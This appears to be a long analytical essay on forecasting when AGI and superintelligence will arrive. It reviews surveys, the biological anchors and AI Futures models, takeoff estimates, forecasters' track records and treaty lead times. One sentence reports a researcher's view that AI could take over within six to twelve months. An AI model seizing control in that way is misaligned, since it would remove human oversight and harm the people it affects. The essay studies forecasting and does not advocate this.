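People who forecast AI as a hobby or a job tend to expect AGI sooner than researchers do. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a survey of forecasters whose median was 2030 for AI better than humans at every cognitive task. The researchers Grace surveyed gave 2047 for a similar definition. The forecasters volunteered for a survey about AI progress, which probably explains some of the difference.

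### Biological anchors, a model from 2020

A forecaster can also build a model, which at least shows where the date comes from. The best-known older example is the biological anchors report that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It forecasts "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution, and reaches its date in four steps:

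1. Estimate how much computing the human brain does. Cotra's central figure was about 10^15 operations per second.
2. Use the brain to estimate how much computing it would take to train transformative AI. A person who has lived for about thirty years has used roughly 10^24 operations. All the nervous systems in the history of evolution used perhaps 10^41. Most of Cotra's weight went on values in between, based on training a brain-sized neural network with known methods.
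3. Estimate how much computing a developer could afford each year. This depends on budgets and chip prices. Better algorithms also help, because they achieve the same result with less computing, so Cotra converted them into extra "effective" computing power.
4. Find the year in which the affordable amount reaches the required amount.

The last step is simple if effective computing power grows at a steady rate. Suppose, for illustration, that training needs 10^34 operations, a developer in 2020 can afford 10^25, and that amount grows tenfold every three years. Reaching the requirement takes nine tenfold increases, or 27 years, so AI arrives in 2047. If training needs only 10^30 operations, AI arrives in 2035. Cotra was unsure of the requirement by many factors of ten, so she spread her probability over the whole range. Her median arrival date was about 2050.

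The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reviews later work along these lines. A model by Tom Davidson put AGI in 2040, but computing power and algorithms both improved faster than he expected, and with newer data the model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI, gives 2034. Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in 2022, so the 2050 figure is no longer a current forecast.

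### The AI Futures model

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the scenario that made the AI Futures Project known, describes how superhuman AI might arrive within a few years. The group considered 2027 the most likely single year, though many readers took the title as a firm prediction. The group's medians were somewhat later, because AI can't arrive in the past but might take decades longer than expected.

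The group's model looks at AI's measured abilities instead of the brain. It runs through three stages.

**From today to an automated coder.** An automated coder is an AI good enough that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The original version of the model started from METR's measurements of an AI's time horizon, the longest task it can handle. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours in April 2026.

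In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, guessed that an automated coder would need a horizon of one year, or about 2,000 working hours, which is a little over ten doublings away. He estimated four months per doubling, so a simple extrapolation gives about three and a half years, or late 2029.

The model then adjusts this extrapolation for possible shortages of money, chips and electricity, which would slow progress, and for AI that helps with AI research, which would speed it up. It also assumes that each doubling will come faster than the one before, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling would never reach. Kokotajlo's own median was mid-2028.

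**From an automated coder to a superhuman AI researcher.** Automating AI research requires both programming and what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and working out what the results mean. This stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher's taste and a company no longer needs human researchers.

At this stage of the model, AI improves AI without human help. The model projects this progress first to AGI and then to superintelligence. The group defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The gap between a superintelligence and the best humans must be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

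Nobody knows the right values for most of these quantities, so the group runs the model many times with different values. The model's probability of reaching a milestone by a given year is the share of runs that reach it by then. The authors then adjust the results by hand. In August 2026, for example, Brendan Halstead thought the model's probability of nearly 90% for an automated coder by January 2035 was too confident, and lowered it to 80%.

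The August version, which the AI Futures Project published after a delay, added another way to date the automated coder. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the model tracks how fast the amount above 1 is doubling. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 now and at 20 for an automated coder, with a doubling every five months. The amount above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19:

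5 months × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21 months, or about May 2028.

Kokotajlo's date depends more on the doubling time than on how useful AI is to programmers today. A survey of Anthropic's staff suggested an uplift of 4, and a METR study found at most 1.2, which METR thought was too low. With everything else unchanged, an uplift of 4 gives September 2027 and an uplift of 1.2 gives May 2029, a difference of 20 months. If the doubling time is ten months instead of five, the date moves to early 2030.

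The group also made a forecast from AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. But the same people guessed the inputs for each method, and they admit they may have unconsciously favored values that confirmed their existing views.

### How the group's dates have moved

AI Futures Project has published its forecasters' past medians, so readers can see how they changed. The table uses the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) for forecasts up to January 2026 and its subsequent updates for later ones.

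| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Eli Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027*) | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | November 2028 | Not stated in the text |

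The April 2026 entries were calculated by subtracting about a year and a half, the amount by which the group said its medians had moved. The August entry comes from a reader's comment quoting Kokotajlo's forecast.

The dates moved later during 2025 mostly because the authors fixed their model. With Lifland's estimates, the new version's date for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder, was about five years later than the old version's. About two of those years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before then. The old model had assumed that software improvements never get harder to find, and it contained a bug. Assuming slower growth in staff and computing power added about a year, and accounting for the computing power that experiments need added about another. The rest came from updating other estimates, including the pace of the METR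 trend.

The forecast moved by five years mainly because of corrections to the model, so the later dates weren't a sign that AI had stalled. A change that large is also a reason to doubt the model's precision. In early 2026, coding agents improved faster than the group expected, and the median dates moved earlier again.

The largest recent change in forecasts came on 10 November 2026 with *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It responded to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up was due to AI. On those figures, AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They wrote the update in a hurry and warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would change the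 main conclusion.

The same update gives a 35% to 65% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. This very early forecast rests heavily on one estimate about one company. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

The group also assumes in its current forecasts that nobody deliberately slows AI down, which makes the forecasts more useful for judging how soon a treaty is needed. A forecast that allowed for government restrictions might give a late date because the forecasters expected a treaty to succeed, and that date would be little evidence that the treaty can wait.

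### From AGI to superintelligence

Estimating when superintelligence will arrive from an AGI forecast also requires an estimate of takeoff, the transition from one to the other. Researchers have tended to expect a slow takeoff. The median respondent to Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level machines and 75% within thirty years. In Grace's 2022 survey, the median estimate of the chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions was 10% within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 60% within thirty years.

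Lifland expects a much faster transition. In December 2025 he gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within one year of an automated coder, and a 60% chance within three. He also counts from an earlier milestone, since an automated coder comes before AGI.

The disagreement is largely about whether AI research speeds up or slows down once AI does all of it. Better AI finds improvements faster, but the easy improvements run out. In the AI Futures model, the balance between these determines how long it takes to double the pace of research, compared with the doubling before. Suppose the first doubling takes six months:

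- If each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the last, ten doublings take about 19 months.
- If each takes 1.2 times as long, ten doublings take about 13 years.

The model behind *AI 2027* used roughly 0.7. With Lifland's estimates, the December 2025 version has a median of 1.2, although the doublings still get faster in 38% of its runs. Both figures leave out the growth of computing power. The newer model adds it back, so its takeoffs are faster than the second case suggests. Some take a few months, while in others a burst of progress stalls until companies build many more chips. Kokotajlo trusts the model's takeoff forecasts less than its forecasts of when AGI will arrive, and he doesn't expect much new evidence to settle the matter soon.

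Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, questions whether faster AI research would bring equally fast progress in other fields. An AI company can test a new training method on its own computers, but an AI may need data from the outside world to become an expert in medicine or diplomacy, and collecting it could take much longer. METR's findings concern only the automation of AI research, so they don't help to resolve this question. Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic's speed-up came partly from more computing power for experiments.

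Tadepalli slightly overstates the November update by describing it as a prediction of superintelligence in 2027. The 35% to 65% refers to AI that matches top experts, and the AI Futures Project treats superintelligence as a further step. But the objection also applies to that step. The objection is strongest for abilities that AI can only acquire slowly, through contact with the world, and weaker for software and cyberattacks, where a machine can practise against other machines. A military superintelligence would need some abilities of both kinds.

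### Forecasters who expect it later

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, is among the best-known forecasters with long timelines. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* gives his median for the full automation of remote work as 2045, which is also the proposed treaty deadline.

Erdil and Lifland largely agree about how quickly AI will improve on tests, but Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that they disagree about what follows from high scores. AI could do very well on research tests while its abilities outside research and the wider economy changed slowly. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the timelines for *AI 2027*, was also more cautious than its partners and expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive.

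In a survey for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, about three quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence because they lack a proper understanding of the physical world.

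A researcher can think that today's method will fail and still expect somebody to find a better one before 2045, especially with so much money and talent in the field. LeCun, for example, wrote in 2024 that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, observed in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025) that industry leaders and traditional sceptics now give dates between three and twenty years away. Predicting human-level AI in the first half of this century used to be bold. Toner opens with an 8,500-word post from 2016 which argued that advanced AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. Someone who gave it only a 10% chance today would count as a sceptic.

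Toner's range, counted from 2025, ends in 2045. It covers participants in this debate and leaves out the many researchers who never name a date. Grace's surveys and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel include more of those researchers, and respondents in both give AGI a substantial chance of arriving after 2045.

Some prominent people have since shortened their forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI safety, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Both were reacting to the same METR report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Mowshowitz also notes that many sceptics remain.

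### The chance before 2045

The table below gives the chance of arrival by the end of 2044. Figures marked "interpolated" lie on a straight line between the probabilities the source gives for an earlier and a later date. For the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, the figure also accounts for their 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century.

Some entries need more guesswork:

- Metaculus forecasters put the even-chance date in 2033. In an older forecast, the date with a 75% chance was about nine years after the median, and the table assumes the same spread today.
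- Kokotajlo's range uses his December 2025 view that there was a 6% chance of no AGI even in 2050. A straight line gives 81%, but his probability is concentrated in the early years, so the true figure is probably higher.
- The superintelligence figures for the researcher surveys combine the arrival dates with the takeoff answers above. For Grace's survey this means using takeoff answers from 2022 with dates from 2023.
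- Lifland's superintelligence figure multiplies his chance of an automated coder by the end of 2041, at least 57% by interpolation, by his 60% chance of superintelligence within the next three years. It leaves out slower takeoffs, so it is a minimum.

The institute's panel gave no date for superintelligence. The closest substitute is its estimate of the chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to the rise of humans.

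| Forecast | What has to arrive | AGI before 2045 | Superintelligence before 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace's team, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 14% (interpolated) | No figure |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | Better than 90th-percentile professionals at office work | 29% (interpolated) | 11% by 2040 (substitute) |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, spring 2026 | Same | Under 40% | 8.5% by 2040 (substitute) |
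| Grace's team, 2023 | HLMI | 44% (interpolated) | About 10% (interpolated) |
| Cotra, 2020 (history) | Transformative AI | Under 50% | No figure |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 (history) | Most professions, at a typical human's level | About 50% | About 20% (interpolated) |
| Erdil, 2025 | Full automation of remote work | About 50% | No figure |
| AI Futures Project's survey of forecasters | Better than humans at every cognitive task | Over 50% | No figure |
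| Lifland, December 2025 to January 2026 | Top-expert level at virtually all cognitive tasks | Over 50% | At least 34% (interpolated) |
| Metaculus, 2026 | Public system that passes exams, a Turing test and a robotics task | 75–80% (extrapolated) | No figure |
| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | Top-expert level at virtually all cognitive tasks | 81–94% (interpolated) | No figure |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Same | At least 35–65%, the chance by the end of 2027 | No figure |

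## How reliable have forecasts of AI been?

Forecasters put the chance of AGI before 2045 anywhere from 14% to 94%, and their track records might show whom to believe. People have published dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and some of the famous early ones were far too soon. More recently, researchers have scored many smaller predictions about tests, games and company revenue. Since about 2022, most forecasters have underestimated AI progress.

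### Seventy years of dates

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, studied a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected. Ninety-five of these gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the year with a 50% chance if the forecaster named one. If a forecaster gave a date only for superintelligence, or for some partial kind of AI, he used it unchanged.

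The predicted dates varied widely, and two experts could easily differ by fifty years. The most common prediction put AI 16 to 25 years away, accounting for 21 of the 62 expert predictions and 13 of the 33 non-expert ones. Fifteen predictions had already failed by 2012, and they showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested and rejected the theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 gave a date within five years of it.

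Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else, but that comparison was based on a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the database had no column for expertise. It had a column for how each person had reached the date, and one entry was "expert authority", which meant roughly that the prediction relied on an expert's intuition. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently treated the 62 predictions with that entry as the experts' and the other 33 as the non-experts'. Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was a mistake.

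Armstrong then regrouped the same predictions by the kind of person who made them:

| Who made the prediction | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups do differ, and the people working directly on AGI expected it soonest. They may know more, but people who expect AGI soon are also more likely to work on it. Even after the correction, forecasters tend to guess that AGI is 10 to 25 years away, though this tendency is weaker among ordinary AI researchers.

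A date about two decades away is convenient for a predictor because it's close enough to make their work sound important but too far away for anyone to check during their career. The year 2045 is 19 years away, which is where a person with no real information would put it. It could still be right. Shane Legg's 2011 forecast of 2028 was a similar distance ahead, about 17 years, and it looks more plausible now than it did then.

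The database also overrepresents people who like making predictions. In the 1970s Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, surveyed computer scientists, and most of them were right not to expect human-level AI by 2014. The few well-known public predictions from before 1980 were too optimistic. Michie's survey covered about ten times as many people as those predictions did, but it counts as only one entry among the 95.

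AI Impacts points out that when predictions differ by a century, many of them have to be wrong, but the whole spread may still be informative. It is more worrying that old and new predictions in the record look fairly similar, which suggests that decades of evidence may have barely affected them.

Armstrong and Sotala had good reasons to expect AGI forecasts to be unreliable before they looked at the data. People become good at forecasting when they quickly find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do, and nobody has had that experience with AGI. They also distinguish "grind" from "insight". A manager can estimate how long a video game will take because it is mostly a known amount of work, but nobody can say when someone will have an idea that the field is missing. Much of today's disagreement is about which of these AGI requires. If it needs only more computing power and more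 training, a trend line is a decent guide, but if Ilya Sutskever is right that it needs new ideas, the predicted date could pass without AGI.

A follow-up, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), examined several well-known cases and found that experts were generally overconfident and that models did better than expert judgement.

### Forecasts with a score

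Questions with clear answers make a fairer test. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, some of them superforecasters and others experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. They answered 172 questions, and 38 now have known outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* On AI, both groups had given low probabilities to what then happened:

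| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
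| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four events were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would give a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' would give about 1 in 500. But all four happened because language models improved much faster than expected, so the table is closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones. The combined figures therefore overstate how far off both groups were.

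The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to be removing at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they were. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The group's median was clearly more accurate than the typical individual, but there was no evidence that it was more accurate than assuming the trend would continue.

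The most recent scoring covers the period when AI progress sped up. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared superforecasters, AI experts, the public, company leaders and himself over about 18 months. Benjamin Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, and had joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025. He reports these questions, among others:

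| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest task AI completes with 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
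| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts were more optimistic than most of the panel's on both tests, but still far too low. He says that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what company leaders promised within six months took six to eighteen months.

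The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium problem in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem of that kind by the end of 2027.

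He blames part of his error on hedging. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he assumed it would partly return to the older, slower trend, but it didn't. He also misread test scores. On a steady exponential path, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a tiny gain near the bottom can mean that much larger ones are close.

Todd's scoring has limits. He chose the questions and graded himself along with everyone else. In March 2025 he had argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so a finding that progress is faster than people think supports his own position. Some of the dating is also debatable, since the Forecasting Research Institute gave 1.5 hours, not three, as the longest 80% time horizon in April. And most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now.

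A different set of questions gives nearly the opposite result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions. Of the five it had settled by September, only the one about an olympiad gold medal had come true. The failures included the claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The website is anonymous and its sample is tiny, so the 20% success rate means little. Still, the two lists are compatible, because forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on tests, while famous people overestimated how soon it would replace workers.

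At least one careful forecast was too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed in their scenario, a figure they revised to about 75% in July. They had expected AI to score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%. At 65% speed, something the scenario puts two years away would take about three. Revenue, however, grew slightly faster than they predicted.

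Forecasters may have erred the other way in the past. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) mentions a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. The pattern of forecasters underestimating AI progress is only about four years old, and this earlier finding is a reason not to treat it as a law.

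### What AI researchers got right and wrong

In 2016 Katja Grace's team asked researchers about 32 narrower milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* checked the milestones in February 2023 and counted ten that AI had reached. The researchers' answers implied that AI would have reached about nine by then.

The scoring used the Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. The researchers scored 0.21, modestly better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to everything. They would have done worse if they had put every milestone 1.5 times further away (0.26) or 1.5 times closer (0.29), so on average their dates were about right. AI progressed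 faster than they had forecast in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

The 2022 survey asked about the same milestones, and its forecasts were poor. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, compares it with the 2016 survey. He counts six milestones that came later than the 2016 respondents expected and six that came earlier. All nine milestones he could check against the 2022 answers came earlier than expected, and eight of them fell outside the respondents' 90% ranges.

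| Milestone | Median date in 2016 | Median date in 2022 | When it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Explain its own moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
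| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021–2022 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |

The last date is based on the open problems Todd reports. The survey also required the machine to come up with the theorems itself, but 2066 still looks like a huge miss.

Respondents to the 2022 survey predicted that AI would take years to do several things it had already done. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey ended and reached five more milestones, which respondents had placed four to ten years away. Alexander's explanation is that many of them weren't really thinking about dates. If people say "five to ten years" simply to mean "hard, but we're getting there", they will give the same answer in 2016 and in 2022. Over those six years, the predicted date for a typical milestone moved back by three years. The 2016 group may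 therefore have been partly lucky, because its mid-range guesses happened to match the years when language models took off.

Some of these grades are matters of opinion. Alexander counts the history essay as done, while the other scoring doesn't. A milestone can also look late because no laboratory tried hard to reach it. The survey asked what a leading laboratory could do within a year if it tried, and none seems to have tried very hard to win at Angry Birds. AI models have since done better at games. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May and that a newer Claude model, Fable, finished Pokémon FireRed in June after about 50 hours of play, which already falsified one of the writer's predictions for the year.

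### Does short-range skill carry over to AGI?

The people who did best on these questions disagree about when AGI will arrive, so picking out the most accurate forecasters doesn't give us a date. In the tournament, accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-run dangers, including AI. Similarly, in a survey that asked people to predict test scores for the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that those who expected AGI soon and those who expected it late were about equally accurate.

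That survey also shows how quickly a forecast can become outdated. Its median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, close to the actual result of 40.7%, but some people had answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that o3 scored 24%, already above the early respondents' median for the end of 2025. People who answered after the announcement predicted much higher scores.

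Forecasters can predict a test score one year ahead mostly by extending the recent trend. To predict AGI, they also have to know how long the trend will continue and which score on which test would amount to AGI, and their track record includes no test of either ability.

There is also no agreed way to judge whether an AGI forecast was right. If someone had predicted in 2020 that AGI would arrive in 2026, Greg Brockman would say they were right, while Demis Hassabis would say they were two or three years too early. The tournament dealt with this by asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, which is a slightly odd question but one that will be settled soon. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

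AGI will also arrive only once, which makes it very hard to judge whether a probability given for it was right. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and checking this takes many events. This can be done for ordinary questions. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), a study of about a million resolved forecasts found that crowds were generally well calibrated, though biased in some highly consequential areas. AI questions seem to be harder than average. Alexander cites an analysis of Metaculus in which the site's advantage over a simple formula was 0.88 points on 56 AI questions, compared with 1.25 on all questions. Even a perfect record on resolved questions wouldn't show that the same crowd can predict when an unprecedented invention will arrive.

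### The wording, the sample and the crowd

Survey questions that ask for the probability of a milestone by a given year tend to produce later forecasts than questions that ask when it will reach a given probability, and the difference can be large. In 2016, researchers asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 50% chance of existing gave a median answer of 40 years, but those asked for the chance of HLMI in 40 years gave a median of 30%. For an AI-written song good enough for the top forty, the first group's answer was a 50% chance in ten years and the second's was 27.5%. In a sample of ten milestones, though, asking for the probability produced later forecasts for five, earlier ones for two and no difference for three.

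Asking about occupations instead of tasks made an even bigger difference. In 2016 the survey gave 2138 for occupations and 2061 for tasks, so the 69-year gap in the 2023 survey was not a fluke. The published date also depends on judgement calls in fitting a curve to each person's answers and combining the curves, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Someone who will accept only a 10% risk of a treaty coming too late can't learn much from a survey in which the wording alone shifts the answer between 30% and 50%.

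Forecasts also depend on who is asked. In Armstrong's regrouped figures, AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to give a forecast of 10 to 25 years. A survey at an AGI conference will therefore produce an earlier date than a survey of everyone who publishes on machine learning, even if every respondent is honest.

Forecasters herd when they adjust their answers toward other people's. Metaculus users can see the crowd's forecast, and most people who write about AGI read each other. Herding is hard to distinguish from many people reacting sensibly to the same news, as several did to METR's November estimate. Either way, the forecasters' errors fall in the same direction and stop cancelling out.

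A small calculation shows how much this costs. Suppose each forecaster is typically wrong by ten years, and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is 0.5. The typical error of the average of n forecasts is then

10 × √(0.5 + 0.5 ÷ n) years.

With 2,778 forecasters, the number in Grace's 2023 survey, that comes to about seven years. The average of two forecasters with independent errors would be just as accurate. The correlation of 0.5 is made up, but both groups missed in the same direction on the tournament's AI questions, which suggests that the real correlation isn't small.

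### Is AGI the wrong thing to predict?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticizing AI hype, think the search for a date is misguided. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they argue that nothing in particular happens when a system crosses whatever line people have drawn. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first explosion was unmistakable and obviously important at once. A government would learn very little about what to do next from a company declaring AGI, and people may only be able to agree years later on when it arrived.

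Their longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), explains why they expect the effects to take decades. Inventing a method takes less time than diffusion, the stage in which people and organisations change how they work to use it. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for decades, until they redesigned their buildings and production around them. Adoption is even slower in hospitals and other settings where mistakes are dangerous, because users have to check that a system is safe.

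The events of 2026 support much of this. Brockman and Hassabis disagree about whether AGI is here, and no shock followed Brockman's remark. AI solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, yet GDP and employment look much as most forecasters expected. Revenue fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view less well. Customers were paying OpenAI and Anthropic $100 billion a year by July, sooner than the superforecasters expected, so at least the early part of diffusion is going quickly.

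They had an answer to the test results before the results came in. In November 2025 they published a joint statement with several of the people who wrote *AI 2027*. Both sides agreed that AI would probably soon reach the top of most existing tests but might still fail at mundane tasks. On this view, solving a Millennium problem would be impressive but wouldn't show that the world is about to change. That's a fair reply, but it means that most of the questions forecasters have scored can't provide evidence against their view. Both sides also accepted that a strong form of AGI, if built and deployed soon, would not be a normal technology.

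The argument about milestones is more useful for a treaty on military AI than the argument about diffusion. If nobody can say when AGI has arrived, a ban that takes effect "before AGI" has no clear deadline. Slow diffusion is less reassuring for military AI, which *AI as Normal Technology* explicitly leaves out of its analysis. Armed forces can be slow to adopt new equipment, but a government can order a small cyber unit to use a new system immediately, even if civilian adoption is slow.

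### What the record means for a date like 2045

AI forecasters have made notable errors in both directions. In the last few years, they have underestimated what AI can do, especially in mathematics and programming. If they are still doing so, AGI will come sooner than their medians suggest, and 2045 looks even later as a deadline. But in the twentieth century several well-known people expected human-level AI almost immediately, and in 2023 AI's physical skills still lagged forecasts. If today's forecasts of around 2028 are also too early, AGI would still have to come much later than predicted to miss 2045. Forecasts have been that wrong before; Armstrong and Sotala cite a 1970 article that said AI was just around the corner.

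Forecasters' ranges have also been much too narrow. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked readers for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no answer could have fallen within more than half of them.

Past misses give a rough guide to how wide a forecast range should be. The 2016 survey put theorem proving 50 years away and it took ten, a factor of five. The 2022 survey put it 15 years away and it took four. The misses on ChatGPT's milestones were far larger, but they were among the worst in the record. A reasonable rule is an 80% range that runs from a fifth of the median waiting time to five times the median. Someone whose median forecast for AGI is about ten years away should give a 10% chance that it comes within two years and a 10% chance that it takes more than fifty. The factor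 of five is a judgement, and another reader might choose three or eight.

The next table applies this rule from the end of 2026 and compares it with a narrower range, from half the median wait to double it. The figures assume that AGI arrives eventually and that the probability follows a bell curve on a ratio scale.

| Median date | Chance by the end of 2045, narrow range | Chance by the end of 2045, wide range |
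|---|---|---|
| End of 2029 | Over 99% | 93% |
| End of 2036 | 88% | 70% |
| End of 2056 | 20% | 36% |

For people who expect AGI soon, admitting more uncertainty lowers the chance that it arrives before 2045, but not nearly enough to make that deadline safe. It raises the chance for people who expect AGI late. With the wide range, someone whose median is 2056 would have to accept a 36% chance that AGI arrives before a 2045 deadline, even though the deadline is eleven years before their median, and a 10% chance that it arrives by the end of 2032.

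## How far ahead of the technology must a treaty be agreed?

Governments usually need several years to turn a proposal into a treaty that binds anyone, and sometimes they fail. The table below covers seven arms control treaties open to all or most states. In the table, formal talks begin when states start working on the kind of text they eventually agree. The last two columns are calculated using months, so they can differ slightly from the gaps between the years shown.

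| Treaty | First proposed | Formal talks began | Text agreed | In force | Years from talks to text | Years from text to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | 1960 | 1966 | 1966 | 1967 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 1997 | 2017 | 2017 | 2021 | 0.3 | 3.5 |
| Protocol on blinding lasers | 1986 | 1994 | 1995 | 1998 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958 | 1965 | 1968 | 1970 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
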